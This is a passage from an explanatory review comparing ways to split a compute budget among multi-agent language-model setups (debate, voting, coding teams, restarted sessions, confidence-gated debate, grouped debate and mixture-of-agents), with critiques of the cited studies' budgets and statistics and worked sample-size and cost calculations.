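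Records of the runs suggest why results on these two tasks differed so much. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team with a lead agent assigned the recipe to one member, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately, and each found material that the others lacked.

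On financial analysis, separate agents scored about 20 points higher than a single agent, and debate added about six more, so most of the gain didn't depend on debate. Debate beat separate agents on five of the six benchmarks, but the separate agents' answers weren't combined by voting, so this doesn't show that debate beats voting.

### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues report that all structures had the same reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns (exchanges of reasoning and response), and a debate took 26.1. If both used 4,800 reasoning tokens, the single agent had about 670 per turn and the debaters about 180.

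The paper reports a 263% "overhead" for debate, which is the increase in turns from 7.2 to 26.1. In one place it describes this overhead as extra tokens, which would contradict the equal budgets. Its figures for successes per 1,000 tokens also imply that debate used about 2.9 times as many tokens as a single agent, though these figures may include the text that agents read as well as their reasoning.

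The step limits were also unequal. Three agents with three steps in each of three rounds can take 27 steps, while the single agent can take ten. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes the budgets as only approximately matched. If debate had more resources overall, its losses are still good evidence against it, but part of its gain on financial analysis may come from the extra work. Thinner budgets would also explain less of the poor planning results, and needless division of the work would be a more likely cause.

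### How turns grow with the team

Kim and colleagues fitted this formula for the number of turns taken by n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The last column below divides 4,800 reasoning tokens by the number of turns.

| Agents | Turns from the formula | Reasoning tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 880 |
| 3 | 24 | 200 |
| 6 | 69 | 70 |
| 10 | 157 | 31 |

The formula is least reliable for large teams. It is based on the averages of the five structures, which had at most four agents, so the figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations. Structure matters as much as size. Three separate agents took 11.4 turns and three debaters took 26.1, but the formula gives 24 for any three agents.

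From these figures, the researchers conclude that each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents. Their own test of teams of one, three, five, seven and nine agents fits this conclusion poorly. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker of the two models tested, did best with seven agents and got worse with nine. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, peer debate did best with a smaller team. Extra agents may help a stronger model less, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

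### Do agents stop helping above 45%?

The journal title refers to the claim that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression with 19 predictors. With everything in standard units, the relevant part is:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent score

The effect is zero when the single-agent score is 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. This threshold is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 coefficient were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above.

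In the main regression, the interaction between single-agent score and team size is significant, with a p-value of 0.004 (the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect). But the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. Accounting for this raises the p-value from 0.004 to 0.105. A separate correction for testing 19 predictors raises it from 0.004 to 0.084. Both corrected values are above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers call the interaction a directional pattern.

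They still call saturation their most robust finding because the single-agent score remained significant after both corrections. However, that score's coefficient is positive, so it shows that teams score well on tasks where a single agent scores well, not whether adding agents helps.

The paper also reports that the 45% rule was right in 94% of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores give that figure if each case compares the single agent with the best of the four teams. Peer debate alone fits the rule less well. Across the 18 model-benchmark pairs in the score table, debate beat the single agent in five of the nine below 45% and in one of the nine at or above it.

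Chance could produce some of this pattern. Each score is based on 20 tasks, so a single agent can fall below the threshold by chance, which makes the team look helpful, or land above it by chance, which makes the team look unhelpful.

Tests on newer models gave mixed support. On web research, debate raised Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50% but GPT-5.2 only from 45% to 48%. In an outside test on customer service tasks, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the team scored 13 and 22 points below the single agent in the two cases where the single agent was weak and should have left room for improvement. Customers supplied information turn by turn, so the team couldn't divide the work in advance. Its planning agent also never saw the tool descriptions, which may have made this team unusually weak.

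Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" in their journal abstract. Even that description seems too strong for debate, which often failed to help below 45%.

### A condition for beating one agent on the same budget

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) gives a more general way to compare a team with a single agent. Extra compute can be used to improve one agent or to add more agents, so the team outperforms the single agent only if combining answers improves results faster than giving one agent more compute.

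The main model covers questions with two possible answers. An agent's lead over guessing is μ, where accuracy is (1 + μ) / 2, so an agent that is right 55% of the time has a μ of 0.10. While μ is small, a single agent's μ grows in proportion to compute^β. If β is 0.2, ten times the compute multiplies μ by about 1.6, which raises accuracy from 55% to 58%.

The team votes in layers. Groups of b agents each take a majority vote and send the result to a higher group, which votes in turn. Each layer multiplies a small lead by:

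α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × v)

Here v is the gain from one independent vote, which is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. Three constraints limit the team:

- **Shared errors.** The correlation ρ, which also determines effective team size, pulls the gain from voting toward 1, meaning no gain.
- **Lossy messages.** The reliability γ is 1 if every message arrives intact and falls by 0.02 for each 1% of messages that the receiver misreads.
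- **Limited context.** An agent with room for 8,000 tokens can read at most eight messages of 1,000 tokens. A larger team needs more layers, and each layer passes on its results with some loss.

A team of N agents multiplies the lead by N^s, where s = log α / log b. It can outgrow a single agent only if s is greater than β, and even then it needs a large enough budget to cover the cost of messages. For groups of five:

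| Correlation ρ | Messages misread | α | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.88 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 1.45 | 0.23 |
| 0.57 | 5% | 1.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.97 | −0.02 |

If β is 0.2, the team can beat a single agent in the first three rows. In the fourth, voting still helps, but one agent with more compute improves faster. In the last row, α is below 1, so every layer weakens the lead and a deep enough team ends up guessing.

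The exponent s can never exceed one half in this model, so no such team can outgrow an agent whose β is 0.5 or more. The model's best split gives each agent's own work β / (s − β) times as much compute as its messages. With β at 0.2, the two amounts are about equal when s is 0.39, but an agent's own work gets more than six times as much when s is 0.23. A team whose s is only slightly above β should therefore have fewer agents that each do more work.

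Liu, Kong and Pei tested the theory in computer simulations of votes, without language models. With groups of five and 20% of messages misread, leads grew at low correlations and collapsed at high ones. The change occurred close to the predicted correlation of about 0.24. This confirms the mathematics under its own assumptions. They also point to similar patterns in Kim and colleagues' results, but did not measure β, γ or ρ for those teams.

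### What coding teams gain per added dollar

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) measured what extra agents add for their cost, using newer models. The teams had to rebuild 200 programs, using each program's documentation and a working copy whose code was hidden. A lead agent assigned work to other agents and combined the results. The models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6: Sol (the strongest), Terra and the much cheaper Luna.

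Teams made entirely of Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. To compare ways of using the extra money, the researchers calculated:

efficiency = (team's reward − single agent's reward) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

Reward reflects how well the rebuilt program does on hidden tests. Each extra $100 spent raised reward by 3.8 points when Sol workers only explored the program and planned, by at most 2.4 points when they wrote or tested code, and by 1.4 points when they did all three jobs. Using workers only for planning matched the reward of using them throughout, at half the cost.

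The difference was larger with cheap workers. With Luna planners under a Sol lead, each extra $100 added 51 points, but with Luna agents writing the code, it subtracted 12 points. The planners only had to report what they found, whereas the lead had to build on any faulty code the Luna agents wrote.

The benefit of adding agents also depended on their job. Two Luna planners raised reward by 3.2% over a single Sol agent, and sixteen raised it by 7.1%. Using more than four agents to write or test code brought little further gain. According to Samway and colleagues, planners kept finding new facts about the hidden program, while extra coders only divided the work into smaller pieces. The team-size results come from a single run, so the small differences are uncertain.

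Letting agents send messages while they worked did not raise reward. Sol and Terra teams scored about the same as they did without messages, and Luna teams lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were progress reports to a lead that would receive the results anyway.

The teams and single agents did not have equal budgets, so the efficiency figures show which kind of help was worth most, but not whether a single agent with several times the money, or several independent attempts, would have done as well. Planning may also matter less on other tasks. On a smaller benchmark that supplied the outline of each program, workers were most useful for writing code.

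### Three sessions instead of one or ten

Long tasks also require a choice between letting one agent keep working and having it start again. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice on open-ended problems where a program scores every attempt, such as packing shapes into a small space. It rated results on the Elo scale, best known from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

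Independent attempts provide a simple baseline. If one batch has n attempts and another has m, and every attempt is equally likely to be the best, the odds that the best one is in the first batch are n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds exactly 400 Elo points.

Several of the coding agents in the test at first improved faster than this within a single session, because they could build on their earlier work. All of them later slowed to below 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. After that, it is better to spend tokens on a new session than on continuing the old one.

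On one packing problem, the rule suggested dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions. This split scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones, equivalent to winning about 82% and 88% of comparisons, respectively. The suggested split also beat both extremes on a machine-learning benchmark. The best number of sessions depends on the task and the agent, and it increases with the budget.

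### What carries over to question-answering debates

The problem of each agent doing too little work applies here only if the budget limits tokens. With twelve calls, every debater can still write a complete answer, however the calls are split. With a small budget of reasoning tokens, adding agents leaves each one too few tokens to reason properly, as in Tran and Kiela's test.

The formula for turns does not apply to a standard debate either, because doubling the agents there only doubles the calls. The 45% threshold also does not rule out an exchange on exam questions. Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams were already well above it and still gained from their first exchange, although a vote with the same number of calls might have done as well.

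Debaters that answer from the same prompt also lack the main advantage of the financial and planning teams, whose members found different information. They could gain this advantage by searching different sources, but different evidence is not enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave copies of an open model separate pieces of evidence, their debates did worse than both guessing among the four options and a control in which agents read mismatched messages.

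The session result partly carries over. It supports looking for a split between one long attempt and many short ones, but it relies on a program that identifies the best attempt. On exam questions, a vote usually has to select the answer instead, and ten more attempts add little if the agents share the same mistake.

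## How should a budget be split for a given task?

No split is best for every task. The safest approach is to test a few splits on questions from the task itself and choose the cheapest one that doesn't meaningfully lower accuracy. This is hard mainly because detecting a one-point difference takes thousands of questions. Some methods avoid a fixed split by using extra calls only on questions whose answers are uncertain, or by changing which answers each agent reads.

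### Start with independent answers

If the budget is twelve calls per question, the first step is to collect twelve independent answers to each of a few hundred questions with known correct answers. These are enough to estimate the accuracy of a single answer and of a vote among any number of agents up to twelve.

They also show how strongly the agents share errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.57, effective team size rises only from 1.48 with four agents to 1.65 with twelve, so the eight extra votes add very little.

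The search can end at this stage if the twelve answers nearly always agree and are right, because one call is then enough. It can also end if the right answer rarely appears among the twelve, because a stronger model will probably help more than any split.

Extra calls help least on easy questions. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted their 1,000 exam questions by how often Llama 3.1 70B solved them in 20 attempts. Using 15 to 20 times the compute of a single answer raised accuracy by 2.2 points on questions the model solved more than 75% of the time, 8.5 points on those it solved 25% to 75% of the time, and 9.0 points on the rest, where accuracy still reached only 17.4%.

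### Run a pilot with two, three and five agents

Bertalanič and Fortuna use small teams to predict how varied the answers of a larger team would be. They recommend at least 200 questions for each team size:

1. Run the debate with two, three and five agents, and record every agent's final answer.
2. For each question, calculate the effective number of answers, 2^H.
3. Divide by the number of agents and average over the questions. This gives the efficiency R(N).
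4. Find the values of c and β that best fit R(N) = 1 / (1 + c × (N − 1) × N^(−β)).

If β is close to zero, the ceiling on the number of effective answers is about 1/c. The curve fitted to copies of Qwen2.5-7B on hard word problems gives 1.55 effective answers for five agents and 1.70 for twelve, so the larger team adds little.

The efficiencies in the paper's worked example don't match its fitted curve, which matters to anyone checking a calculation against them. The example lists 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65 for two, three and five agents, but the curve gives 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31.

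For teams of up to thirty agents, the predictions of variety were off by 5.5% to 11.9% on average with copies of one model, and by 27% with mixed models. Bertalanič and Fortuna also predicted accuracy from the same pilots, with average errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points for copies of one model and errors of up to 7.2 points for mixed teams. Many of the differences between splits are no larger than these errors, so a pilot can rule out large teams but can't choose between 4 × 3 and 6 × 2.

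Nguyen and colleagues predict the best team size without running any debates. Their method applies when a small context window is the limit. They measure a single agent's accuracy with its replies capped at several lengths, then choose the team size with the highest value of:

lead of the right answer over the most common wrong one × √(effective team size)

Suppose the lead is 0.68 with two agents, 0.66 with three, 0.60 with four and 0.47 with five, and the correlation is 0.3. The formula gives products of 0.84, 0.90, 0.87 and 0.71, so three agents are best. With 26 to 79 calibration questions, the chosen size had an accuracy within 1.4% of the best size's. If the window is large, reading leaves most of the room for reasoning, and the formula favours more agents.

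### Compare and price the splits

The next step is to run the remaining candidates on the same questions. The table shows the cost of five of them, assuming a 100-token question, 300-token answers, agents that read only the previous round, and input tokens that cost a fifth as much as output tokens.

| Split | Calls | Total tokens | Price relative to 12 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1 | 4 | 1,600 | 0.33 |
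| 2 × 2 | 4 | 2,800 | 0.40 |
| 12 × 1 | 12 | 4,800 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 14,400 | 1.50 |
| 6 × 2 | 12 | 15,600 | 1.56 |

The size of the vote that a 2 × 2 debate (two agents, two rounds) can be compared with fairly depends on how the budget is measured. The debate is equivalent to a vote among four agents in calls, about five in price and seven in tokens. All three votes can be computed from the twelve independent answers, with no new calls.

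Taking the token counts from the test's logs is better than assuming them. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, debaters wrote 16% fewer tokens than voters on school mathematics but 26% more on biographies.

The splits can also share their first answers. The 6 × 2 debate can start from six of the twelve independent answers, the 4 × 3 debate from four and the 2 × 2 debate from two. Testing these three debates and the vote then takes 28 calls per question instead of 40. Sharing makes the comparison more precise too, because a lucky set of first answers helps all the splits.

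Before seeing the results, it helps to fix a reference split and the largest acceptable loss. Suppose the reference is the 12 × 1 vote, the acceptable loss is two points, and a test on 1,200 questions gives each difference a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points:

- The 2 × 2 debate scores 0.4 points below the vote. Its true loss is probably no more than 1.8 points, so it passes.
- The 4 × 1 vote scores 1.2 points below. Its true loss could be 2.6 points, so it fails.
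- The 6 × 2 debate scores 0.8 points above. The interval includes zero, so there is no good evidence that it is worth the higher price.

The choice is the 2 × 2 debate, which uses 40% as much of the budget as the vote. With only 50 test questions, almost no split is worse by a statistically significant margin, so it would be a mistake to use that criterion alone and pick the split that needs the least budget.

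### How many questions does the comparison need?

When two splits answer the same questions, only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If *d* is the share of such questions and *δ* is the gap to detect, the number of questions needed is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × d / δ²

On each question, the difference in score is 1, −1 or 0, with a variance of about d. The average over n questions therefore has a standard error of √(d/n). A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 standard errors, and 7.84 is 2.8 squared.

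If two splits differ on 6% of questions, detecting a one-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.06 / 0.01², or about 4,700 questions.

| Share of questions that differ | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,352 | 588 | 261 | 94 |
| 6% | 4,704 | 1,176 | 523 | 188 |
| 12% | 9,408 | 2,352 | 1,045 | 376 |
| 20% | 15,680 | 3,920 | 1,742 | 627 |

Most published tests are smaller than this. At 6%, a test with 100 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more, and one with 1,000 questions can detect gaps of 2.2 points or more. *MADIAVE* had 1,610 items, enough to detect a gap of 1.7 points, but only one of the three leads it reported for two agents was that large.

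The true share may be higher than 6%. The two error estimates for *MADIAVE* correspond to shares of about 5% and 11%. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) compared a single answer with a debate on six tasks, and one was right and the other wrong on 8% to 33% of questions.

Running 4,700 questions at 28 calls each takes about 130,000 calls, which makes sense only for a system that will answer far more than 4,700 questions. A smaller project can use a few hundred questions to rule out large losses and otherwise choose the split that uses fewer calls. This means adding calls only when there is evidence that they help, which seems right given how small most measured gains are.

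### Why the published advice conflicts

Researchers have made at least four different recommendations, each under different conditions:

| Advice | Calls | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents for two rounds (Huang and Caragea) | 4 | GPT-4o, product attributes | No comparison with a vote among four |
| Four agents for two rounds (Wunderlich and colleagues) | 8 | Llama 3.1 70B, exam questions | Best of twelve debates, only 1.3 points above the best vote |
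| Three to five agents that revise alone (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | 9 to 15, over three rounds | Small models, tasks they get right over half the time | Revising alone makes some models less accurate |
| Independent voting on a small budget (Wunderlich and colleagues) | About 3 | Llama 3.1 70B, exam questions | Gives no advice on when to stop voting on larger budgets |

The advice to vote applies when the budget is at most three times the compute of a single answer, partly because even the smallest debate with an exchange takes four calls. Voting may still be a good choice at larger budgets, such as twelve calls.

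The advice to revise alone is based on the point where extra agents stop adding variety. The gain in accuracy can still be small, as it was on hard exam questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest about ten agents for tasks that a model usually gets wrong.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debating agents used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as agents revising alone. But when Wunderlich and colleagues had a single agent repeatedly refine its answer, the agent scored lower than it did without refinement.

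*HCP-MAD* (2026) also supports using two debaters. It describes a staged system that stops when agents agree and sends only unresolved questions to a debate between two different models. Adding more debaters left accuracy about the same but used many more tokens. Two agents may be enough there because the earlier stages have already resolved the easy questions.

### Debating only on doubtful questions

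A simple way to vary the split is to start with three independent answers and stop if they agree. If they agree on 70% of questions and the rest get all twelve calls, the average is 5.7 calls per question. The weakness is that the process also stops when all three agents give the same wrong answer.

The iMAD method decides after a single model call whether to debate a question. In that call, one agent answers the question, argues for a plausible alternative, and then gives a final answer with a confidence score for each side. A program extracts 41 features from this text, such as hedging words, readability and the type of question. A small neural network combines them with the confidence scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.7, three agents debate the question. Otherwise, the method keeps the single agent's answer.

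Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others, using Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Task | One answer | 5 × 1 vote | Always debate | iMAD | Tokens saved compared with always debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 68% |
| General exams (MMLU) | 86.8% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.3% | 74.5% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 70% |
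| Images and outside knowledge (OKVQA) | 88.3% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 67% |
| Everyday images (VQA-v2) | 77.5% | 77.6% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 60% |
| School science (ScienceQA) | 86.0% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 57% |

iMAD consistently uses much less computation than debating every problem. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, except on school mathematics, where debate would have turned right answers into wrong ones on 14.0% of the problems and iMAD skipped most of those debates.

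That result may not carry over to other setups, because the single-answer score looks low. Yoa and colleagues found that the same model scored 88.4% on altered versions of these problems. Fan and colleagues capped replies at 512 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. They also set the temperature to zero by default. If they used that setting for the votes too, the five answers would have been nearly identical, making the vote a weak baseline.

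The method fails when a wrong answer is worded confidently. On MMLU, iMAD corrected 3.4% of the answers through debate but skipped debates that would have corrected another 3.5%. Many of these questions are short and factual, so the wrong answers contained few signs of hesitation.

In the confidence-guided method by Yoa and colleagues, the leader (the agent that answers first) gets help if the least likely token in its answer was too improbable or the model was torn between many possible tokens. The help comes in stages:

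1. A devil's advocate attacks the solution, and the leader revises it.
2. If the leader is still unsure, a collaborator offers hints, and the leader revises again.
3. If doubt remains, an expert points out what the leader is missing, and the leader gives a last answer.

None of the helpers may state the final answer. A question takes between one and seven calls, and most take one. With GPT-4.1 mini on 500 mathematics problems, the leader called helpers on 21% of problems when the probability threshold was 0.50. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increased that share to 43% and token use by about 70%, but accuracy rose only from 74.1% to 75.1%.

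The method can also be combined with voting. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vote among five runs of the method scored 88.0% on the same problems, compared with 86.4% for seven ordinary answers that used almost as many tokens. The difference is eight problems, too few to show which is more accurate.

Yoa and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In the first, a confident wrong answer never reaches a helper. Forcing a debate might not fix this, because helpers running on the same model often share the mistake. In the second, the leader accepts a valid criticism but can't work out the correct solution.

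A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for token probabilities. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, Qwen rated its confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for almost every answer, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with the token probabilities.

*SVR-MAD* (2026) instead tests answers through debate. An agent earns a higher score if it keeps its answer after reading the others, and the debate ends when one agent's score passes a threshold. This cut token use by up to 61% while matching or exceeding the accuracy of the best competing debate method. However, an agent that persistently keeps a wrong answer could also pass the threshold.

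### Changing who reads whom

Liu and colleagues' GroupDebate method reduces how much agents read by dividing them into small groups. Agents answer independently, then read full replies only from their own group. After two rounds, the system summarises each group's discussion. All agents read the latest summaries before the next round, and a vote decides the final answer.

Splitting the debaters into groups used up to 47% fewer tokens than ordinary debate on MMLU and up to 31% fewer on GPQA. In a 5 × 3 debate between copies of GPT-4, it also raised accuracy on MMLU from 79.0% to 83.7%. With six copies of GPT-3.5 over four rounds, two groups of three had the highest accuracy, at 76.1%, compared with 74.7% for three pairs and 68.8% without groups.

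The saving is smaller on a twelve-call budget. In a 4 × 3 debate with two pairs, under the price table's assumptions and with summaries half as long as answers, the total falls 23%, from 14,400 tokens to about 11,100. But writing the two summaries raises the number of calls to 14.

Liu and colleagues compared GroupDebate with voting and got mixed results. On competition mathematics with GPT-4, forty votes scored 62.8% and GroupDebate 57.2%, with about the same number of tokens. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, GroupDebate scored 90.2% on these problems and forty votes 78.2%. The R1 result may overstate debate's advantage. R1's single answers scored only 39.3% on GPQA, well below the 50.7% of DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's long reasoning, so a length limit or a fault in reading the answers may have lowered R1's scores without debate.

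In an independent test by Fan and colleagues, GroupDebate with five agents scored 82.6% on MMLU, 4.2 points below a single answer, and used 17 times as many tokens. Summarizing a group's arguments can also leave out the only sound one. Liu and colleagues have no theory of the best group size or of why grouping sometimes raises accuracy.

In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to decide which of the previous round's answers each agent should see before it replies. The training rewards choices that turn a wrong answer into a right one and penalises the reverse. Their 3 × 3 debates combined a Grok model, GPT-4.1 nano and Mistral Small 3.2.

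| Task | Full debate | Learned reading | Best independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 65.7% | 68.2% | 64.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.5% | 68.7% | 63.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 63.7% | 66.3% | 66.2% |

The evidence is too thin to support Ye and colleagues' view that this is the first debate method to beat voting on every benchmark at equal cost. Each test had only 100 questions, and on MMLU-Pro the method beat a vote that cost about a fifth less by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The method also costs 98% to 99% as much as a full debate. It needs labelled training questions, and the network may need retraining when a model changes, which is a practical concern because the provider retired one of the three models during the study.

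### Mixture-of-agents

Mixture-of-agents replaces the final vote with a model that writes one combined answer. In the first layer, several models, called proposers, answer independently. In each middle layer, every proposer reads all the answers from the layer before and writes an improved one. In the last layer, a single model, the aggregator, reads the latest answers and writes the final one. The number of calls is:

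models × (layers − 1) + 1

Wunderlich and colleagues tested different numbers of models and layers, using copies of Llama 3.1 70B on their exam questions. Five models with four layers, or 16 calls, scored 71.4%, compared with 70.0% for the best debate and 68.7% for the best vote. The most efficient combinations had one more model than layers: three models with two layers, four with three, and five with four. On other reasoning tasks, and again with the 8B model, two of these three combinations were among the most efficient.

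With twelve calls, the rule allows four models and three layers, which takes nine calls. The smallest version, with three independent answers and one combined answer, may be the better choice. It takes four calls and scored 70.1%, as high as any debate in the test. Under the assumptions in the price table, it uses about 2,500 tokens, slightly fewer than a 2 × 2 debate, so it is worth testing too.

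The ranking of the methods is uncertain. The test had 1,000 questions, but confirming a lead of 1.4 points would take about 2,400 if mixture-of-agents and debate differ on 6% of questions. When Yoa and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on mathematics, mixture-of-agents scored 72.0%, one point below a single answer, and used about seven times as many tokens.

Weak proposers lower accuracy more than a weak aggregator does. With five models and four layers, replacing the 70B aggregator with the 8B model lowered accuracy only from 71.4% to 69.6%. Replacing the proposers instead lowered it to 52.9%, because the strong aggregator couldn't recover good reasoning that no proposer had written. A team of three strong and two weak proposers scored 67.5%, which was lower than three strong proposers scored with half as many layers and a quarter of the calls.
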